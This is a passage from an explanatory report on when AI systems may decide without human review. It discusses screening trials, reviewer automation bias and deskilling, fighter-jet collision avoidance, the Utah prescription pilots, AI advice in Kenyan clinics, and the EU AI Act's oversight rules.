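| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

In the trial, radiologists using the AI found more cancers, with less reading and no more false alarms. The 12% reduction in cancers diagnosed between screenings was not statistically significant, but the trial showed that the AI-supported system was not substantially worse on that measure.

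The trial had no group in which the AI read scans alone, so it can't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI. It shows that the AI and radiologists together did better than two radiologists, which is the comparison a screening programme needs when deciding whether to adopt the AI. A programme that wanted to remove the last radiologist would need a trial that tested the AI alone.

The design may explain much of the success, because the AI directed radiologists' attention to the scans that needed it most instead of handing them every scan for approval. The 2026 meta-analysis also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, but that finding is exploratory, because those experiments may differ from the others in other ways too.

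### Why reviewers miss errors

According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, catching errors depends on how detectable they are, how capable the overseer is, and what the overseer can do about them. Human review can fail because of any of these factors.

People often trust a machine's answer over their own judgement. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that when researchers showed radiologists wrong suggestions, the share of correct readings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Experience reduced the drop, but not enough for a hospital to rely on it. Explanations don't reliably solve the problem. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, even when the system displayed a visual explanation.

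Reviewers may also check the wrong things. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw AI agents that wrote code. The participants ran tests and inspected the output, but not in ways that would have exposed the hidden defects. They were as confident on tasks where they missed the defects as on tasks where they found them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a clearer display of an agent's work. With it, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

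Reviewers pay less attention when errors are rare. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that even a motivated person can't keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. A reviewer who checks 50 cases a day will see about one error a day if the machine is wrong 2% of the time, but only about one a month if it is wrong 0.1% of the time. As the machine improves, the reviewer gets less practice at recognising its errors and has less reason to expect one.

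Careful review takes time, too. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes another trial, in which 92 physicians made treatment decisions about written cases. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points but added about two minutes per case. At that rate, a doctor who saw 20 patients a day would need another 40 minutes, and reviewing 1,000 decisions a day would occupy more than four people full time. An employer that bought the system to save labour will be tempted to give reviewers much less time. Wu and colleagues conclude that checking every case won't be sustainable as AI systems produce more recommendations.

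Another AI can do some of the checking. Wu and colleagues had models review each other's medical advice, and teams of models from different companies did better than teams of models from a single company, probably because their mistakes overlapped less. The teams improved only when a strong model did the final review.

When review fails, the reviewer may still get the blame. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column in The Straits Times, describes Madeleine Clare Elish's idea of the "moral crumple zone". Like the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, a person in an automated system can absorb the responsibility for its failure, despite having had little control over it.

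*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that require such oversight. The evidence suggests that people can't oversee algorithms as these policies expect. The policies therefore make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and vendors shift the blame to front-line staff. In Michigan, investigators took part in thousands of the fraud findings that the unemployment agency later reversed.

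Green argues that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and get public approval before adopting the algorithm. He does not conclude that governments should let algorithms decide alone. The agency is the right party to bear the burden of proof, although it will often find the evidence expensive to collect.

### Whether reviewers keep their skills

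Bainbridge also warned that operators lose skills they no longer use, even though automation still relies on them to take over when something goes wrong. Some of the first evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as they work.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The study covered only examinations done without AI. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of these in the three months before the software arrived and in 22.4% in the three months after.

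The study was observational, and Zhou points out that the two groups of patients differed in sex and use of sedation. The researchers adjusted for some differences but did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect what they find. Three months is also a short time to lose skills built over decades, so the doctors may instead have been paying less attention on days without the software.

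*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no lasting loss of skill among 13 doctors in Norway. The study covered 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period when the doctors used AI, and measured skill by counting the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
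|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise among inexperienced doctors while they used AI was statistically significant. Six of the 13 doctors were worse afterwards than before, five were better, and two had not changed.

The two studies can both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other examinations when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. That would be more reassuring for a hospital that permanently stops using the software than for one that uses it most days and expects doctors to work without it when it fails.

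New staff who rely on AI may never learn to find its errors. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes an Anthropic trial in which 52 software engineers did a coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, those who had used AI averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was especially wide on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a reviewer needs most. Airlines deal with the same problem by encouraging pilots to fly by hand occasionally.

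### Where nobody can act in time

Human review is impossible if the harm happens before a person can respond. For example, a tight turn can drain blood from a fighter pilot's brain, and a pilot who passes out can't respond in time. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, 75% of F-16 pilot deaths happen when a working aircraft flies into the ground.

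The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it takes control, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. It follows fixed rules and does not learn. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) reports an early case in which it saved a pilot who had passed out. Fighter Sweep, a military aviation site, gives the details of a student's dive from 17,000 feet, with the ground about 15 seconds away. The system began to recover the aircraft at 8,760 feet and 652 knots. Pilots often stay unconscious for longer than 15 seconds, so waiting for the pilot's approval would have meant a crash.

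According to Air Combat Command, the Air Force tested the system on 103 flights with 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failures. By the rule of three, these results show only that the system probably fails less than once in about 550 recoveries. That is enough, because a crash is almost certain without it, and even a system that failed one time in ten would save most of the pilots.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 13 pilots in 12 incidents. The manufacturer's count includes only successes, so it doesn't give a failure rate, but in each incident a crash was otherwise likely.

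The system takes control only to recover an aircraft that is about to hit the ground, and only for a few seconds. Defence Blog notes that a pilot who is awake can override it. An unnecessary recovery usually interrupts the flight for a few moments, while a missed one can kill the pilot, so the system should act without approval even when its prediction is somewhat uncertain.

Time pressure is a much weaker argument against human review when the machine's action can't be undone. The Financial Times column describes military targeting software that cuts the time for a decision to strike from hours to minutes or seconds, leaving people little real control. But commanders can choose to slow targeting down, which isn't possible with an aircraft diving at the ground.

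People are also poor at taking over at the last second from a machine that usually works. In a Volvo experiment that the column mentions, almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road.

### Appeal, learning and accountability

Defenders of human review can argue that it has purposes besides catching errors. People affected by a decision may want someone to hear their side. Reviewers' corrections can show developers where a system fails, and a named person can answer for the result. These are good reasons to involve people, but not all of them require someone to approve every decision in advance.

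A human reviewer can hear an appeal after the decision, when the affected person may supply facts that the machine never had. That works for a frozen bank account, but not for an operation that a surgeon has already performed. It also requires that the appeal come before the harm, which did not happen for Grant Bauserman in Michigan.

Records of routine approvals will understate how often the machine is wrong, because a reviewer who has just seen the machine's answer tends to agree with it. Developers would learn more from experts who judged a random sample of cases without seeing the machine's answers.

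Accountability is the strongest of these reasons for human review, because a person who signs a decision has a motive to care about it. But it is fair to hold the signer responsible only if they had the time, information and authority to refuse. Otherwise, responsibility should fall on the organisation that chose the system and set the workload. Some laws require a person to make the decision, regardless of whether review reduces errors.

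### Measuring a review step before relying on it

An organisation can test its reviewers much as it would test the machine, by giving them cases with known answers, some with deliberate errors. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, this way on short financial briefs. Each brief was either correct or contained one wrong figure, such as a number from another company or one with two digits swapped. The same method would work with people, and the correct briefs are essential because they show how often a reviewer overturns a right answer.

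The formula for detection rates gives the number of test cases needed. Testers need about 96 planted errors to measure a catch rate of about 50% to within 10 percentage points, and about 2,270 correct cases to measure a 1.5% rate of mistaken corrections to within half a percentage point. An organisation that tests only whether reviewers catch errors needs far fewer cases, but it won't measure the mistaken corrections that made review harmful in the example at the start.

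Tests must also keep reviewers' working conditions normal, with their usual caseload and no warning about which cases are tests. If a fifth of the test cases contain errors, reviewers will be more alert than in a job where errors are rare. Mixing planted errors into ordinary work at a realistic rate avoids this, but someone must remove them before they take effect.

Measures that are easier to collect can mislead. Reviewers may overturn few decisions because the machine makes few errors or because they aren't really checking. For example, the low override rate at the US Veterans Administration was not evidence that its automated disability ratings were right. *Looks Fine to Me* found that neither reviewers' activity, nor their confidence, nor the correctness of the final result showed whether they were really overseeing the agent.

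The most useful test compares the machine alone, the person alone and the two together on the same cases. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) shows how to report the results for each person. With an AI advising them, individual physicians corrected between 35.4% and 47.2% of their initially wrong diagnoses, and the paper compares this with the share of right diagnoses that each physician changed to a wrong one. When a person reviews a machine's decisions, the corresponding rates are the share of the machine's errors that the reviewer corrects (*c* in the formula) and the share of its right decisions that the reviewer changes to wrong ones (*f*). An organisation should measure both again whenever the machine changes, because the more accurate the machine is, the lower *f* must be, for a given *c*, for review to reduce errors.

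## What changes when experts are scarce

A shortage of experts is one of the oldest arguments for automation. Two of Waterman's five justifications for building an expert system were that the expertise is scarce and that many places need it. Those systems gave advice, whereas an autonomous system can work where there is no expert at all. That strengthens the argument, but it also leaves nobody to notice the system's mistakes.

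Scarcity changes the baseline for judging a system, which is what would happen to people without it, but doesn't make the system more accurate. A program that does worse than a specialist may still do better than a long wait, a less trained worker or no service.

### Counting the cases found

Suppose 10,000 people in a district have diabetes, and 1,000 of them have an eye disease that needs treatment. Local specialists can examine 4,000 people a year, and they detect 95% of the cases they see. An autonomous program in ordinary clinics could reach 9,000 people. It detects 87% of cases and correctly clears 91% of people without the disease, which is roughly how IDx-DR performed in its main trial.

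| | Specialists examine everyone they can | Program screens, specialists see referrals |
|---|---|---|
| People examined | 4,000 | 9,000 |
| Sick people found | 380 | 783 |
| Sick people wrongly cleared | 20 | 117 |
| Sick people nobody examines | 600 | 100 |
| Specialist appointments needed | 4,000 | 1,512 |

The program wrongly clears almost six times as many people as the specialists, but it finds twice as many cases. It would still find more than the specialists if it detected only 43% of the cases it saw. A regulator who compared it only with a specialist would see that the program misses 13% of cases and the specialist 5%, and might reject it. Neither figure includes the 600 sick people whom nobody examines.

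The change is worse for the 4,000 people who used to see a specialist, because the program finds 348 cases among them instead of 380. The whole gain comes from the other 5,000, who used to get no screening. If the specialists kept their patients and the program screened only the others, the district would find 815 cases, but the program's referrals would need 840 appointments that the specialists don't have.

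The result also depends on choosing the right alternative for comparison. Having no service is seldom the only alternative, since a clinic could send photographs to specialists elsewhere or train its nurses to read them. A company selling a screening program has an incentive to compare it with no service.

### The people a system still needs

In the earlier cost example, the machine should act alone only if its chance of error is below about 2.2% (65 ÷ 3,000). If asking a person also causes a delay that does 300 worth of harm on average, the limit rises to about 12% (365 ÷ 3,000). A shortage of experts therefore justifies letting the machine decide less certain cases, although more of its decisions will be wrong.

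The same shortage makes those mistakes harder to find. Testing requires specialists to supply reference answers, and a district with few specialists can't easily spare them. It will probably rely on a trial from somewhere else, with different patients and equipment. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* notes that in eye screening, taking the clinician out of the process increases access but removes continual feedback once the program is in use, because IDx-DR and its rivals never receive a specialist's conclusions about the patients they clear.

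Finding a disease also helps only if someone can treat it. Suppose the specialists in the example have 500 appointments a year. The program still makes better use of those appointments, because about 260 of the 500 referred patients they see will be sick, compared with 50 if they examined people at random. But more than 500 sick people would be left on the waiting list, and treatment takes up appointments too. If the program broke down or the company withdrew it, the specialists could not screen 9,000 people themselves.

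### The trial of IDx-DR

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the study that led the FDA to authorise IDx-DR. The researchers argued for autonomy partly on the grounds of access, noting that fewer than half of patients with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations.

The trial enrolled 900 adults with diabetes at ten US primary care sites in 2017. None had been diagnosed with retinopathy, and the trial excluded people with lasting vision loss, blurred vision or floaters. Existing clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. Expert photographers then took wider, three-dimensional pictures and scans of the same patients, and three graders at a specialist reading centre decided by majority who had more than mild disease. IDx paid for the trial, but an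 outside contractor locked the software beforehand and kept the company away from the results.

The researchers could fully analyse 819 participants, of whom 198 had the disease.

| Measure | Result | 95% confidence interval | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of sick people detected) | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% | 85% |
| Specificity (share of healthy people cleared) | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% | 82.5% |
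| Participants with usable photographs | 96.1% | 94.6% to 97.3% | |

The program exceeded both targets, though the confidence interval for sensitivity extends below 85%. The formal test was easier to pass, since it only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. About a quarter of participants needed eye drops to widen their pupils before the program accepted their photographs.

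The program missed 25 sick people, most of whom had milder disease. It caught 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed a threat to their sight. A milder case missed this year may be caught next year if the patient comes back. An almost identical program had detected 97% of cases in the laboratory, where graders worked from the same limited photographs as the software. The trial used better reference pictures, which showed disease that those photographs could not.

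Human specialists also miss cases. Abràmoff and colleagues cite three studies in which ophthalmologists who examined eyes through a lens detected 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same standard. The trial did not include ophthalmologists, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests the 95% assumed for specialists in the worked example was too high.

A specialist, however, would look for more than one disease. The program did not flag six participants with a sign of possible glaucoma, or 13 with changes that can accompany macular degeneration, another cause of sight loss, because it was not built to find either. A patient who takes "no retinopathy" to mean "healthy eyes" could be worse off than one who knows their eyes have not been checked.

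### Liability, limits and uptake

The FDA authorised IDx-DR for adults aged 22 or over with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, which matches the people in the trial. The manufacturer accepts liability by contract in place of the clinicians who use the device. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls this arrangement innovative but exceptional. The arrangement suits the device because a family doctor who can't read a retina can't catch its mistakes. It also gives the company a reason to keep the device away from patients it was never tested on.

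The program is now called LumineticsCore, and the manufacturer reports that over 1,000 clinics have it. If each clinic screened ten people every working day, together they would screen about 2.5 million people a year. According to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*, more than 30 million Americans have diagnosed diabetes, so even this optimistic estimate would cover only about one in 12. Authorising the program in 2018 has therefore not yet ended the shortage of screening.

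Competition among autonomous screening programs has grown. EyeArt is on the market, and *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials of another program, AEYE-DS, in over 1,200 patients. The best evidence that autonomy improves access is the randomised ACCESS trial, in which an autonomous program raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100%.

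### Rejected photographs in Thailand

Thailand had about 4.5 million patients and 200 retina specialists when Google tried a similar program there. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist elsewhere, and results could take up to ten weeks. The program could in principle give a result within ten minutes.

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) watched and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. The nurses differed in how well they could read the photographs. Most felt able to spot the disease but didn't know how to judge its severity, so they needed help that the program could provide.

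The program rejected 21% of the first 1,838 images because their quality was too low. Few clinics had a room that staff could darken, which is important for photographing a retina, and slow internet connections delayed uploads. Rejecting a poor image is cautious and is what deferral requires, but under the study's rules, a patient whose image was rejected had to see a specialist, often in another place on another day. Some nurses advised patients against taking part because they feared the patients would make a long, unnecessary trip.

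A program with excellent accuracy on good photographs can therefore add to the specialists' workload. If the program in the worked example could not read the photographs of 21% of patients, it would generate about 3,100 referrals instead of 1,500. The failure rate was only 4% in the study by Abràmoff and colleagues, but their clinics had standard equipment and the staff could use eye drops.

A later Thai study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, analysed 7,651 patients between December 2018 and March 2020. The program was 94.7% accurate for disease that threatened sight, and the study referred 31.5% of patients because of disease, unusable images or poor eyesight. Retina specialists checked every image as a safety measure, so the study did not test the program alone, and it still relied on the experts who were in short supply.

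### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah agreed to let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) cites clinician shortages and the cost of seeing a clinician as reasons for the pilot. Patients who can't get a renewal may stop taking a drug they need, so the baseline for judging the AI includes missed doses as well as doctors' mistakes.

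The limits are fairly tight. The system may renew about 190 common drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed them. It may not start a new drug or change a treatment, and the list excludes pain medicines, ADHD drugs and injections, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. Doctronic charges $4 per renewal and has malpractice insurance for the system. The agreement lasts 12 months, requires monthly reports, and preserves patients' right to sue.

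A physician had to approve every renewal in the pilot's first phase, although news reports often call the pilot autonomous. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* found that the pilot was still in that phase seven months after it began. Physicians are due to check a 10% sample of cases in the second phase and a random sample in the third.

The first five months produced these results:

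| AI's recommendation | Share of requests | Physicians' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | 72% | First reviewer agreed in 91% of cases; first or second reviewer agreed in 97% |
| Don't renew | 28% | Agreed in 69% of cases; called the AI overly cautious in 31% |

The 97% figure is biased in the system's favor because a second physician reviewed only the cases the first had questioned, a step that could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, adds that the reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other, and that an independent evaluation has begun. Agreement between reviewers is weak evidence that a decision was correct, and none of these figures measures whether patients took their medicine more regularly or had fewer side effects.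 The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents after about three months and acknowledged that there was no robust evidence of benefits.

Doctors object that a renewal is a chance to notice problems. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, told Straight Arrow News in *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that a patient may mention a headache or rash, which a clinician can then investigate as a possible side effect. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the AI needs a patient's full medical record by looking at the information clinicians ordinarily have when they renew a prescription. Ordinary practice is the right comparison here too. The AI's questions may add a check if many renewals already happen without a conversation, but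 patients who would have seen a doctor lose the doctor's check.

Utah's medical board learned of the pilot only after it had started, and in April asked the state to suspend it. The state kept the pilot but had dropped two drugs from the list by November, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026).

Since October 2026, a newer Utah pilot has gone further by letting Nolla Health's app examine patients' faces and prescribe any of eight acne creams and gels. A physician approves prescriptions for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, the app sends prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them weekly. After that, a physician checks at least 10% monthly. A hundred patients without a serious mistake would show only that such mistakes probably affect fewer than 3% of patients, which is weak evidence for most drugs. That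 evidence is easier to accept here because the likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, and a patient can stop the treatment.

The state approved two other pilots at the same time. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes one that refills prescriptions and one that plans exercises for pelvic floor problems. Both begin with clinicians reviewing the AI's decisions.

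### AI advice in Kenyan clinics

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, while the mostly rich countries of the OECD average 3.9. In Kenya, clinical officers with three years of training and a supervised internship provide much of the primary care.

In 2019 and 2020, Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, added decision trees for some common conditions to its electronic records. Within a year, the share of care that followed national guidelines rose from 40% to over 90%, partly because of other improvements Penda made at the same time. But the decision trees covered few of the situations clinical officers face, so Penda turned to a language model, GPT-4o. Its tool, AI Consult, reads the officer's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Officers must open a red alert, but they make every decision themselves, so the tool is not autonomous.

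*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 patient visits with and without an AI tool. Independent physicians who read visit notes found that clinical officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Staff of Penda Health, which runs the clinics, and OpenAI, which makes the GPT-4o model the tool uses, ran the study.

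*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. Experts again gave higher ratings to the diagnoses and treatment plans of officers who had the tool. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports the adjusted figure as a 23% decrease, although the raw rate was slightly higher with AI. One of the researchers told the station that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

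The trial also hints at what might happen if the tool acted alone. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of the advice safe and 4% at least somewhat unsafe. Officers fully followed the advice in only 20% of cases, and the experts judged 72% of their decisions about whether to follow it unjustified. The officers probably discarded a lot of good advice, but they could also reject the unsafe 4%. The model also depended on the officers because its only input was what they had noticed and typed.

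Kenya's health ministry plans to use AI to guide the decisions of community health workers, according to *Kenya to Deploy AI in Community Health System to Support Frontline Workers*. The country has over 100,000 community health promoters, who visit households and refer patients. The AI is meant to assist them, but the less training a worker has, the harder it is for them to reject bad advice, so the AI may in practice make the decision.

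### A second-class service

Critics can object that autonomous AI will leave wealthy patients with doctors and poor patients with software. Even if each local decision to use the software is reasonable, together these decisions could make the division permanent.

One reply is that refusing the software does not get patients a doctor. In the worked example, it leaves 600 sick people unexamined. This is a strong argument against a ban, but it leaves out how the software could affect the shortage itself. A government that can point to cheap software may feel less pressure to train specialists. The trials in Thailand, Utah and Kenya could not measure that effect because it would take years to appear.

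Another reply is that the software may not be the worse service. A program that detects 87% of cases compares well with an ophthalmologist who detects 73%. Some people with other options will also choose software for its price and convenience. Nolla's app costs about $5 a month, excluding medicine, while a visit to a dermatologist typically costs $150 to $300. The objection is much weaker if rich and poor patients use the same system, but it still applies to what accuracy figures leave out, such as glaucoma that a specialist might have noticed.

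The fairest standard is probably whether poorer patients get the same quality of evidence and the same follow-up. A low baseline can justify accepting a less accurate system, but the system still needs testing to show whether it beats that baseline. The makers of LumineticsCore developed a version for a cheaper handheld camera, which takes one picture of each eye instead of two and covers less of the retina. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a separate trial of this version at eight primary care sites. This was necessary because results from the better camera could not show how many cases the cheaper one would miss.

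Agweyu and colleagues warn that language models learn mostly from the records and writing of rich countries' health systems and may work poorly elsewhere. Clinics with few experts therefore need local testing more than most but are less able to pay for it. Companies or aid donors that want to introduce autonomous systems there could bring in specialists to label a sample of local cases, and fund treatment for the patients the system refers.

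Permission granted because experts are scarce should also have an end date. If the district in the example hired enough specialists to examine everyone, they would find 950 cases, compared with the program's 783, and the district would no longer have that reason to accept the program's extra mistakes.

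## Decisions that the law reserves for people

Most of the criteria so far become easier to meet as a system improves. A more accurate screening program does less harm and is a better alternative to a specialist who has no free appointments. Some laws and policies, however, limit what a machine may decide no matter how accurate it is. In Illinois, a chatbot may not provide therapy however well it performs in trials. US policy keeps a person involved in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, and gives no error rate that would change this.

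### Arguments for a human decision-maker

Only some of the arguments for laws that reserve decisions for people would still apply to an AI system that never made a mistake.

One argument is that someone must answer for a decision that ruins or ends a life. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and that autonomous weapons leave no good candidate. The programmers can't foresee everything the weapon will do, the commander doesn't choose its targets, and punishing a machine is meaningless.

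The law can make the deployer of an AI system responsible for its mistakes. Hospitals already pay for their nurses' mistakes, the maker of IDx-DR accepts liability for its results by contract, and Michigan paid a settlement over fraud findings that software had made. Liability works for losses that money can repair, but it works less well for a death or a prison sentence, because the payment comes from an institution's budget and the people who chose the system may lose nothing.

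A government could deal with this by naming an official who approves the system and is personally responsible for it. That official would have months to study the evidence, so blaming them for a bad system would be fairer than blaming a reviewer who approves 50 cases a day. Naming an official doesn't fully answer Sparrow's objection, because the official could act carefully and the weapon could still kill the wrong person, but a careful commander's soldiers can also kill the wrong person by mistake.

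Another argument is that people must be able to contest decisions about them. To do so, they have to know about the decision, learn the reasons for it, and reach someone with the power to change it. Wang and colleagues list the lack of a way to contest decisions as one of their seven objections to predictive systems.

Defenders of automation reply that people's decisions are also opaque. Kahneman felt that he understood each officer candidate even though his assessments predicted almost nothing, so his reasons would not have helped a candidate much in an appeal. With software, a lender can rerun a decision with one fact changed, such as a slightly higher income, and see whether the applicant would have got the loan, but it can't do that with a loan officer. The applicant benefits only if the lender runs the test and shares the result.

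A timely appeal to a person can meet the need to contest decisions, even if a machine made the first one. But that person must be able to apply different standards from the software's, unlike the Michigan staff who used the program's own rules.

The remaining argument is that some acts are wrong to delegate, even to a machine that never errs. On this view, the state owes anyone it imprisons or kills the attention of a human being who understands what they are doing. Critics reply that a landmine gives its victim no such attention either, and that if an autonomous weapon killed fewer bystanders than soldiers do, banning it would lead to more deaths.

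Accuracy figures cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about whether a machine should perform the act at all. The argument for reserving decisions for people is most persuasive when the decision is to condemn or kill someone. It is much weaker for decisions that are mostly calculation, such as setting an insurance premium, and its supporters need to explain which decisions it covers.

### The EU's criteria for high-risk uses

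The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, lists "high-risk" uses of AI. Under Article 7, the European Commission can add a use only if it poses at least as much risk to health, safety or fundamental rights as the uses already listed. The Commission must consider 11 criteria when judging that risk. The table applies them to Michigan's fraud software, which was of a kind the list already covers.

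| What the Commission considers | Michigan's fraud software |
|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Finding fraud and recovering money |
| How widely people use it | Unemployment claims across a whole state |
| Kind and amount of data | Wage and benefit records |
| Autonomy, and whether a person can override it | Many findings took effect without review |
| Harm already caused or credibly feared | The agency later reversed 85% of the findings it reviewed that the software had made alone |
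| Severity, and how many people or which groups it affects | Penalties of two to four times the overpayment, in tens of thousands of cases |
| Whether people depend on the outcome and can opt out | They could not opt out if they needed the benefit |
| Imbalance of power | A state agency against people who had lost their jobs |
| How easily people can correct the outcome | Some had lost their homes before any refund |
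| Size and likelihood of benefits | Lower staff costs and recovery of genuine overpayments |
| Protection under existing law | A right of appeal that many people learned of too late |

Most of these criteria concern harm, and several are also used to decide whether a person should check a machine's work. Accuracy counts only indirectly, through past harm and likely benefits, and developers have to meet accuracy requirements only after a system is on the list.

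The Act gives the criteria no weights and no pass mark, so two officials could reach different conclusions from the same facts. The criterion on correction also distinguishes between systems less than it appears to. The Commission considers only systems that threaten health, safety or fundamental rights, and the Act never counts harm to any of these as easy to correct, so nearly every candidate will do badly on that criterion.

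The Commission can add uses to the high-risk list only within eight areas that lawmakers chose: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as benefits and credit, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections. Adding a use outside these areas requires new legislation, however risky the use is. Within them, a system is exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only prepares material for a person's decision. The provider makes that assessment itself, but can't use the exemption for a system that profiles people.

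AI inside a regulated product can also be high-risk if it is a "safety component". The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the first major amendment to the Act, narrows this term to systems that their provider intends to prevent or reduce dangers to people or property. Software that only makes a machine more convenient or efficient no longer counts. The classification therefore depends heavily on how the provider describes its own product.

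### What the EU bans and what it oversees

The law can class a use as high-risk without reserving it for people. A bank, for example, may use AI to refuse loans if it meets requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality and record-keeping.

The EU AI Act bans some uses of AI, including social scoring, emotion recognition in schools and workplaces except for medical or safety reasons, and collecting facial images indiscriminately to build recognition databases. One ban comes close to reserving a judgement for people. Police may not use AI to predict that someone will commit a crime solely from their profile or personality, but they may use it to support a human assessment based on facts linked to a crime. According to the Act's introductory text, AI may support judges, but the final decision must remain human. Courts can use this text to interpret the law, but it is not binding.

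The 2026 amendment added bans on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. EU lawmakers described the non-consensual images as sexual violence. These bans don't reserve a decision for people, because a person's approval would not make any of these images acceptable.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act contains the main duty on human involvement. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 14 Human Oversight*, high-risk systems must be designed so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, to prevent or minimise risks. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, override it and stop it, but nobody has to approve every decision. Whether such oversight catches errors depends on the task and the overseer.

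Lawmakers set a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a watch list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The guide *Article 14* notes that EU or national lawmakers can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider the requirement disproportionate. A false match is most likely to lead to an arrest or a removal in these fields.

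Most of these duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for the eight areas were due to start.

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| The original bans | 2 February 2025 |
| The new bans on sexual images and child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses in the eight areas, including human oversight | 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026 |
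| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028, instead of 2 August 2027 |

The *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, confirms the two December dates. The rules were delayed because the technical standards and the national bodies that were supposed to check compliance were late, which made them more burdensome than lawmakers had expected. For now, a European employer that uses AI to sort job applicants has no duty under Article 14 to oversee the system.

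### Privacy, therapy and health insurance

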